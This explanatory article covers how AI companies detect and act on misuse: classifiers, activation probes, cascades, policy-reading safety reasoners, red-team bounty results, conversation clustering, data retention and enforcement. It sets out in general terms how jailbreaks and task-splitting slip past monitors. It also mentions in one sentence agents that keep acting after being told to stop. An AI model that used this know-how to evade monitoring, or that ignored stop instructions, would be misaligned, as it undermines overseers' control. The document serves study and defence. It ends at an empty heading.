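# Safety operations at AI companies: misuse classifiers, account enforcement and referral to police and national security bodies

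## What do safety operations at an AI company consist of?

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, run a permanent operation to find and stop people who use them to do harm. Software screens users' messages and the models' answers in real time. Employees read a small part of what the software flags, close accounts, investigate the more serious cases and occasionally contact the police. Their teams have names such as "safeguards", "integrity" or "trust and safety". Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. This figure is a poor guide to the number of dangerous users because Anthropic also bans accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer it.

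### One message, from refusal to referral

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that steals passwords from other people's computers. The model itself is the first safeguard. Developers train it to decline such requests, partly by showing it examples of refusals and partly by rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. Often the model declines and the matter ends there.

A user who still wants the program may try a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says jailbreaks generally work by rewording the request, splitting it into steps, or placing it in a different context. It attributes the weakness to the training, which changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a model that refuses to write the password stealer is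 still able to write it. Developers patch jailbreaks as they find them, but if they make the model too cautious, it starts to decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, calls training the first line of defence but judges it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It reports that separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models.

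The usual monitor is a classifier, a trained model that scores text, images or behaviour for signs of a defined kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each checking for one type of harm while the conversation continues. If one detects a request for a password stealer, Anthropic's software can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt (the text that sets out how the model should behave). In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. The classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without using too much computing power or getting in the way of harmless users. Anthropic also runs a simpler check on images, comparing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each upload with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

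A classifier can also flag a conversation or account, marking it as one that may break the rules. A harmless conversation or account that the system flags or blocks is called a false positive. For example, the system might flag a computer security teacher who asks for an example to use in class. Harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, so even a classifier that rarely errs will flag many innocent people.

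Companies have people review flagged messages mainly because software can pick up a worrying signal and miss the intent behind it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives this reason, and describes reviewers who read the flagged message together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the case, pass it up for closer review or find a violation. That account implies that a person assesses every flag, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that staff may review flagged content.

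Enforcement is the action a company takes against an account after a violation, such as a warning, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The user can appeal.

A few cases go on to threat intelligence, where investigators look beyond the single flagged message to find out who is behind the misuse, what they are doing and how. An investigator on the password case would want to know whether the same person controls other accounts and whether the program already has victims. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators study the activity, identify the people behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve classifiers and policies. They may then share their findings with governments, partners or the public. Some of these cases skip the earlier stages because the first lead came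 from an outside partner or public sources.

The last possible step is a referral, in which a company gives police or another authority information about a user on its own initiative. Referrals do not include responses to court orders or the reports of child sexual abuse material that the law requires. OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most of its enforcement, including most bans over violence, involves only the company and the user.

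### Who does the work

Anthropic's Safeguards team combines specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The policy writers decide what counts as misuse. They also bring in outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety, who test the model with difficult prompts to find weaknesses in the rules or the answers. In one such test before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to examine when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed voters to an authoritative source.

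Machine-learning engineers and data scientists build systems that detect violations of the written policy. Some of this work happens before a product launches. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

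Reviewers handle the flags, and investigators take the cases that need more than a reading of the conversation. OpenAI divides the investigative work among three groups. Its Intelligence and Investigations team looks for misuse of the products, "particularly critical or novel harms" according to the job advertisement *Technical Abuse Investigator*, and supplies evidence to the people who write policy and build safeguards. A child safety team does its own detection, review and enforcement. A third group, in the security department, investigates both adversaries who misuse the models and adversaries who try to break into OpenAI itself, according to OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*. Companies also employ people to run urgent escalations, which includes dealing with police and regulators.

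Little of this organisation is new. Trust and safety was already a profession, whose members Jackson (2025) describes as the people who develop, oversee and enforce the policies of social media platforms. AI companies took over its rulebooks and appeals. They also took over its pairing of algorithmic detection with human review, which *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) calls a mainstay of the field. Hash matching was similarly established, and INSEAD Knowledge describes the sharing of hashes between companies as an industry practice.

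AI companies' safety teams took from computer security the practice of studying adversaries as well as offending messages. Threat intelligence and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, also come from that field. Trust and safety and cybersecurity were already converging when chatbots arrived. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) has an annex on what trust and safety could learn from cybersecurity. Its topics include information sharing and threat identification.

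### What changes when the content is a private conversation

Anthropic depends much more heavily on its own detection of misuse than a social network does, because normally only the user sees a chatbot conversation, so there are no other readers to complain as there are with a social network post. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company takes user reports alongside its own proactive detection, but somebody who has just obtained a password stealer has no reason to file one.

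The company's product also writes half of the conversation. Tech Policy Press contrasts chatbots, where an algorithm composes the text even if a person prompts it, with Twitter and Instagram, where people compose most of the content. An AI company can therefore change an answer before anyone receives it, a power that platforms lack over their users' posts. Responsibility for the answer is also harder to disclaim. Social networks seem to accept this responsibility for their own AI tools. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 14 platforms with built-in tools all described measures governing what those tools generate, much as standalone AI companies do, and interpreted this as a heavier responsibility than platforms take on for user posts in general.

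Deleting content, the usual remedy in moderation, is of little use here. A platform can remove a post that is still spreading, but a user may have copied a program out of the chat window within seconds. The company can instead stop the answer in time or act on the account afterwards.

Reviewers handle personal material. People express fear and anger to chatbots, write fiction about violence and ask about its history. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation may read something the user has shown to nobody else. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and confines their work to secure systems.

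### How much the company can see

All of this depends on the company having access to the conversation, which varies with how the user reached the model. Companies can see the most in consumer apps, where they run the account. Anthropic routinely keeps the prompts and answers from these apps, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

Other businesses build their own products on the model through a developer interface (API). By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days, and the logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. But the account belongs to the developer, and the person typing may be the developer's customer, with no OpenAI account to suspend.

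When an AI company's models are resold through a large cloud provider, the provider stands between the company and the customer. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models from its own cloud and monitors their use itself, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review by AI models and then, if necessary, by employees. Approved customers can have the storage and human review switched off, though Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" as a result.

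These arrangements can change within months. In the spring of 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system in which no person had access to prompts or answers. By November, it provided for keeping all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and allowed human review of whatever a classifier flags. Amazon's staff do that review, and Amazon does not share the stored conversations with Anthropic. Google Cloud also keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, but it requires customers to enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. How much Anthropic can see of its model's use therefore depends on which cloud company sold the access, and if a user split a project between the two, each would hold part of the record.

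Zero data retention removes most of the trail. It is a contract under which the provider does not keep a customer's conversations, and businesses that handle financial, medical or legal records often need it to meet their own obligations. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes, but nobody can later set Tuesday's request beside Monday's. (There is one standing exception at OpenAI, which keeps images that it suspects of showing child sexual abuse whatever the contract says.)

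From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required data from its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, to be retained for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Claude Mythos and Claude Fable lines. The company argued that some misuse shows only across many requests, as when someone sends a forbidden question in hundreds of slight variations until one gets through. OpenAI took the opposite approach in August, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across conversations that stay on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but see none of the text.

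In September Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system would let customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and would send flags straight to their staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, while real-time classifiers and enforcement continue to apply.

Both designs should work well when someone steals a bank's login details, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. They look weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the suspect then holds the full evidence. OpenAI can still act on the limited signal it receives, and both companies allow zero retention only for customers they have approved, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's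 involvement, so the developer sees none of that use, and any monitoring is up to whoever runs the model.

The two companies argue for watching patterns over time both to catch misuse and because they worry about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. This part of safety operations is close to alignment research, which studies whether a model's own goals and behaviour are safe even when its user intends no harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) makes a related distinction between safeguards that prevent misuse and safeguards that prevent malfunctions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same detection methods can work against both misuse and misalignment, so a company may be able to use one classifier or one set of logs for both. A company can respond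 to misuse by banning the user and reporting a crime, but if the fault lies in the model, it has to retrain the model or restrict what it can do.

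## How does a classifier decide to stop an answer?

Chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. Holding back every answer until it had been checked would keep customers waiting, so a classifier has to judge the answer before it is complete. Every few words, it scores how likely the conversation is to contain a particular kind of harm. When the score passes a fixed threshold, the software cuts the answer off.

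Anthropic has published the most detail on how to build such a system. Its Constitutional Classifiers are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it built a separate nuclear classifier with the US government. OpenAI has published less about how it trains its monitors, but it describes how they work together in its products.

### From written rules to a score

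*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method. It begins with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The researchers found that listing allowed content was essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

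A language model then turns the list into training examples. An ordinary model would refuse to write the forbidden examples, so the researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse. It writes questions for every category, followed by both harmful and harmless answers. Software creates variations by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. Another automated process generates new attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless questions and answers, collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

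With this method, Anthropic doesn't have to wait for dangerous conversations to happen before training a classifier to recognise them. When a new threat appears, researchers can add a category to the list, generate examples and retrain the classifier.

The classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tunes, which means training an existing model further on one narrow task. The first generation had an input classifier, which scored the user's message, and an output classifier, which scored the answer. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers compare the estimate after each token with the label of the complete answer and adjust the classifier to reduce the difference.

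The software can't undo a decision to stop an answer, so the classifier's highest score so far matters more than its latest one. Training the classifier on that running maximum from the start can be unstable, because it then learns from only one token in each answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore start by training on every token's score separately and shift gradually to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

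### What the threshold trades away

No classifier separates harmful from harmless conversations perfectly. A low threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as chemistry homework questions. To choose thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first fixed how many false positives they would accept. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

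The choice makes a large difference. An early prototype that the researchers tuned for robustness refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Outsiders attacked this version in the main test, a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

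Turning away 44% of messages is impractical for a commercial chatbot, so the researchers rebuilt the system with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and a smaller, cheaper model. In the results they published in January 2025, the new version refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai's traffic than Claude without classifiers did, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

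The 0.38-point difference came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them. The rebuilt system covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to the broader CBRN list, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic. The red-teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the rebuilt system with the low refusal rate.

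Most of this testing looks for universal jailbreaks, which are single jailbreaks that each work on most harmful requests in a field. The reasoning is that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten of ten steps is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection. The model is only an illustration and assumes that the steps are independent. A real attacker can also retry a failed step, although each attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

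Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system. Another apparent success was due to a software fault. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the program around it kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens.

### Reading the question with the answer

Further attacks on the first generation exposed a weakness in its design. The output classifier scored each answer without the user's question, and some answers look innocent without that context. Some requests also look innocent until the model starts to respond.

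*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which reads the user's message and the model's answer together. It scores the message first, then scores each new batch of tokens as the model writes, taking all the earlier text into account. The software stores the computations for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

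When attackers disguise requests and answers to get past a classifier, the model performs worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 49% under one method of evasion and to 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore get poor advice. But because the two methods differed so much, the researchers expected that attackers could find others that reduce performance less. The experiment also did not test evasions that fool only classifiers that cannot see the question, so it does not show how much those reduce performance.

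To compare the old and new designs, Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack them, using eight CBRN questions and a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks on the older design in 695,000 queries, and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

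The improvement required 50% more computation for the system as a whole. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, which is larger than the fairly small model that scored answers in the older design.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a good classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade of two classifiers instead. The first needs less compute and checks every exchange. It passes only the suspicious ones to the second, which decides whether to stop the answer.

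A false alarm from the front classifier adds only a little computation, and the user never notices it. The researchers could therefore set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. At that threshold, it passed on about 10% of all traffic.

The saving is easy to work out. Let the expensive classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The cheap one costs about a third of a unit and reads everything, while the expensive one reads a tenth:

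$$\frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The cascade therefore uses about 43% as much compute as running the second-stage classifier on all traffic. The first-stage classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77% of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from a newer model and better engineering. The researchers attribute a threefold reduction to those two changes alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the 2.3 expected from the rough calculation.

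The weakness of a cascade is that the classifier that uses more compute cannot correct a miss by the one that uses less. This weakness did not show up in the red-teaming. Participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the rate for the exchange classifier alone, and no attack obtained answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty figures therefore measure what a large group of motivated people can do for a prize of this size, and are a less reliable guide to what a small, well-equipped team could do.

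### Scoring the model's own activations

The lightweight classifier used 77% of the compute, so any further large reduction had to come from there. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe.

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, its activations, as it works out what to write next. These numbers carry information about the subject and meaning of the text. The model has to compute them anyway, so a classifier that uses them gets most of its work done for free. A linear probe does very little more. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

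$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^\top \psi_t + b\right)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, which in the best version came from every layer of the model. Training sets the list of weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations per token.

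Such a simple formula is prone to sudden jumps. A single odd word can produce a very high score in a harmless conversation, and one high score is enough to interrupt the answer. The researchers therefore average the raw scores (before $\sigma$ converts them) over a window of the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Averaging the scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. If fifteen tokens each have a raw score of −2 and one has a score of 8, the average is about −1.4, which gives a probability of harm of only 20%. The high-scoring token on its own would give a probability above 99.9%. A passage that is harmful throughout still gets a high average because all its tokens score high. In live use, the software replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it has to store only one number.

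Training has a difficulty of its own. The labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for such an opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each token a weight in the training that grows with its score:

$$w_t \propto e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}$$

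The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can give an innocent opening a low score without penalty, even if harmful content follows. A confident false alarm gets a large weight. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm can end the answer.

The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks got through. The probe did better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as well as its high-compute one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so scientists would suffer most if a company relied on it alone. The attacks were also old, and nobody had designed them to get past a probe, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform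 against attackers who adapt.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's score gave the best results. Combining two separate classifiers helped much less, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The probe's errors may overlap less with the Haiku classifier's because the probe uses the guarded model's activations, while the classifier uses the text.

### The system of January 2026

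The final system puts these parts together. A probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score gives slightly more weight to the probe:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a classifier's decisions without acting on them. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier alone. Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. They found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half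 the detail of an unguarded model.

Cunningham and colleagues give comparable figures for all four designs, with the computation for the older one set at 100:

| Design | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
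| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost. The 40-fold reduction is measured against the most expensive design, but the new design still costs almost 29 times less than the older one. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds less than 1%, which gives a company little financial reason to leave such a classifier out.

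The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% the researchers measured when they ran their own version of the older design. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of January 2025, which suggests a nearly eightfold drop, but the 0.073% is the fairer comparison. The new system refuses slightly more often than either of the designs in between.

Red-teamers found too few vulnerabilities to rank all four designs by robustness. They found one in 198,000 queries, where the cascade's rate would predict between one and two. There is stronger evidence that reading the question and answer together improves robustness. The three designs that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, where the older design's rate would predict about 19. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed half of the questions and the reward structure during testing.

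The 0.05% also includes every refusal, whether or not it was warranted. How many of those users meant harm depends on how rare misuse is, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also runs a classifier that uses little compute before one that uses more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first is a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, works out where the answer belongs in a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's first classifier instead looks for signs of an attack. A topic is probably easier to recognise than an attack, particularly a new kind of attack, but checking by topic means that all of a student's harmless biology questions go on to the model that uses more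 compute.

In July 2026 OpenAI added classifiers that, like Anthropic's probe, use the model's activations. It introduced them with Sol and Terra, two models in the GPT-5.6 family, and kept them for Astra in September. When the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check looks at the content. If the check finds nothing wrong, the answer continues, so a false alarm only delays it briefly. OpenAI uses this system only for higher-risk uses, and it has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

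OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall, the share of dangerous examples that the monitors catch. For biology, recall was 87.7% on users' prompts and 89.7% on the model's answers, but 94.8% overall. This fits Anthropic's finding that looking at both sides of a conversation helps. The benefit was much smaller in cybersecurity. Recall there was 74.9% on prompts, 79.8% on answers and 80.6% overall, so the monitors missed almost one dangerous example in five.

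OpenAI chose difficult examples for this test, including borderline conversations and cases from its own investigators, so the monitors may well do better on ordinary misuse. More importantly, OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with these figures. Recall is hard to interpret without one, because a monitor that flagged every conversation would have a recall of 100%. Anthropic's refusal rates also can't be compared with OpenAI's recall figures, because they measure different things on different material.

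Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has accepted more false positives to make its newer models safer. It said that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, let those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

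Whether a question gets an answer may also depend on the account. For users OpenAI considers a higher risk, Astra itself refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests, and the monitors take in more context. Vetted security researchers and biologists can get help that the system would block for others.

### Training the rules in, or reading them at run time

The safety reasoner also differs from most classifiers in that it reads the rules each time it makes a judgement. Someone training a conventional classifier collects thousands of examples and labels them according to a policy. The classifier learns the pattern in those examples but never reads the policy. Anthropic's constitution likewise shapes the classifier through the training examples. With OpenAI's method, the model receives the policy together with the conversation and reasons about how the policy applies.

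OpenAI first developed this tool for its own use, under the name Safety Reasoner. The company trained a model by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models that work in the same way, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Whoever runs them supplies the policy, so a gaming forum could write one about discussions of cheating, and a shopping site could write one about fake reviews.

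The main advantage of a model that reads the policy is speed. If a company discovers a new type of fraud on a Monday morning, it would have to gather and label examples, then retrain a conventional classifier. With a model that reads the policy, somebody can add a paragraph and have the new rule in force that afternoon. OpenAI uses this approach when it launches products, often starting with a strict policy and adjusting it once it understands the risks better. The method also helps with harms that are too new or too rare to provide enough training examples.

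Another benefit is that the model writes out its reasoning, whereas a probe outputs only a number. If the model blocks a harmless conversation, an employee can read how it applied the policy and may find a badly worded rule. But this approach depends heavily on the policy's wording. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the open-source safety group ROOST, includes advice on how long a policy should be.

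One drawback of classifying from written instructions, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, is lower accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's approach because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a general-purpose model with no special training in applying policies.

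Such training seems to help. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 100%. On a set of moderation examples from 2022, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9%, while GPT-5, a far more capable general model, scored 79.8% in its reasoning mode. On ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to an open-source chatbot, GPT-5 scored 81.0%, against 79.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 79.9% for the smaller. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did not outscore the smaller on either set. Both sets cover general moderation, so they give little idea of how well these models would detect a determined attacker asking about weapons.

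Checking answers also takes computation. A model that reads a policy and reasons about it takes much longer than a probe, which only adds up numbers. In some of its launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computation for safety reasoning, which adds up to about 19% to the computation used for everything else. That is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's first classifiers added, though the two companies may not measure computation in the same way.

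To limit this expense, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which conversations the reasoner examines. In some cases it also runs the reasoner asynchronously, so the answer keeps appearing on the user's screen during the check. OpenAI can still step in if the reasoner finds a violation, but by then part of the harmful answer may already have reached the user.

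## How is misuse found when no single message reveals it?

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project whose parts all look harmless, and some users split up their work for this reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian malware developer. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less reliably once the user broke the project into small web-development tasks and spread them over separate sessions. Other harmful projects consist of work so routine that users don't need to disguise it.

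To find these projects, companies use offline monitoring, the analysis of conversations after they have taken place, often across many sessions or accounts.

### The Russian procurement case

GTG-27006 is Anthropic's label for a Russia-based operation that used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The central figure claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The operation tried to get German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China. It also sought oxygen systems for aircrew, encryption systems, and several thousand solar wafers made for use in space.

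Claude found possible intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, wrote requests for quotes in three languages and drafted tender documents. With software that operates a web browser, it gathered prices for about 40 items per tender and merged the results into spreadsheets. Anthropic says the activity was particularly hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane".

Anyone who read the documents together would have seen the misuse. The emails presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation but asked for delivery to Russia, and briefings for the manager's director openly described the arrangements as a way around European trade controls. One of those briefings would have been almost enough to reveal the misuse, so the hard part was finding them among the price lists.

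Anthropic banned the account and began watching for attempts to open new ones. Its report on the case doesn't explain what first drew attention to the operation, which had also used VPNs to hide its location. The case is good evidence that a harmful project can look like office work, but it gives little support to any particular way of finding one.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described Clio, Anthropic's main tool for examining many conversations at once. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out names and other private details. Software then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups the embeddings, and another model writes a title and summary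 for each group.

Analysts first see these groups of conversations, arranged from broad to narrow. An analyst might open "Writing", notice a large group of formulaic articles aimed at search engines, and mark it for investigation. If a group looks suspicious during a safety investigation, a few authorised employees can read its conversations.

Unlike a classifier, Clio doesn't need anyone to define the misuse in advance. It once found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and removed them. Clio groups text by meaning, so it can find such networks even when the wording varies too much for an exact-text search.

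Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts topics, so it gives little idea of how much deliberately hidden misuse Clio would find. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

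Clio is poorly suited to rare events, because a single person with one very dangerous project may not resemble enough other users to form a group. Its summaries can also make harmless groups sound worse than they are. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model favour clear descriptions of harm. A worrying group title is therefore only a reason to investigate further. According to the 2024 paper, Anthropic took no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

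### Summarising one user's activity

Clio gives a broad view of many users. Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation to look more closely at a single user, and first used it to monitor how Claude operates computers. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the method in February 2025. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit in one prompt, so a model can then read them together and report on the user's overall pattern of activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites specific interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report looks suspicious,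 they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic's own staff compared the short summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues give no such figure for the overall reports, which are harder to check because they rest on broader inferences. Reviewers nevertheless found them highly reliable in practice. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not specifically cover. But apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour it had found was a small amount of advertising spam, so it had not yet had much serious misuse to detect.

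### Account signals

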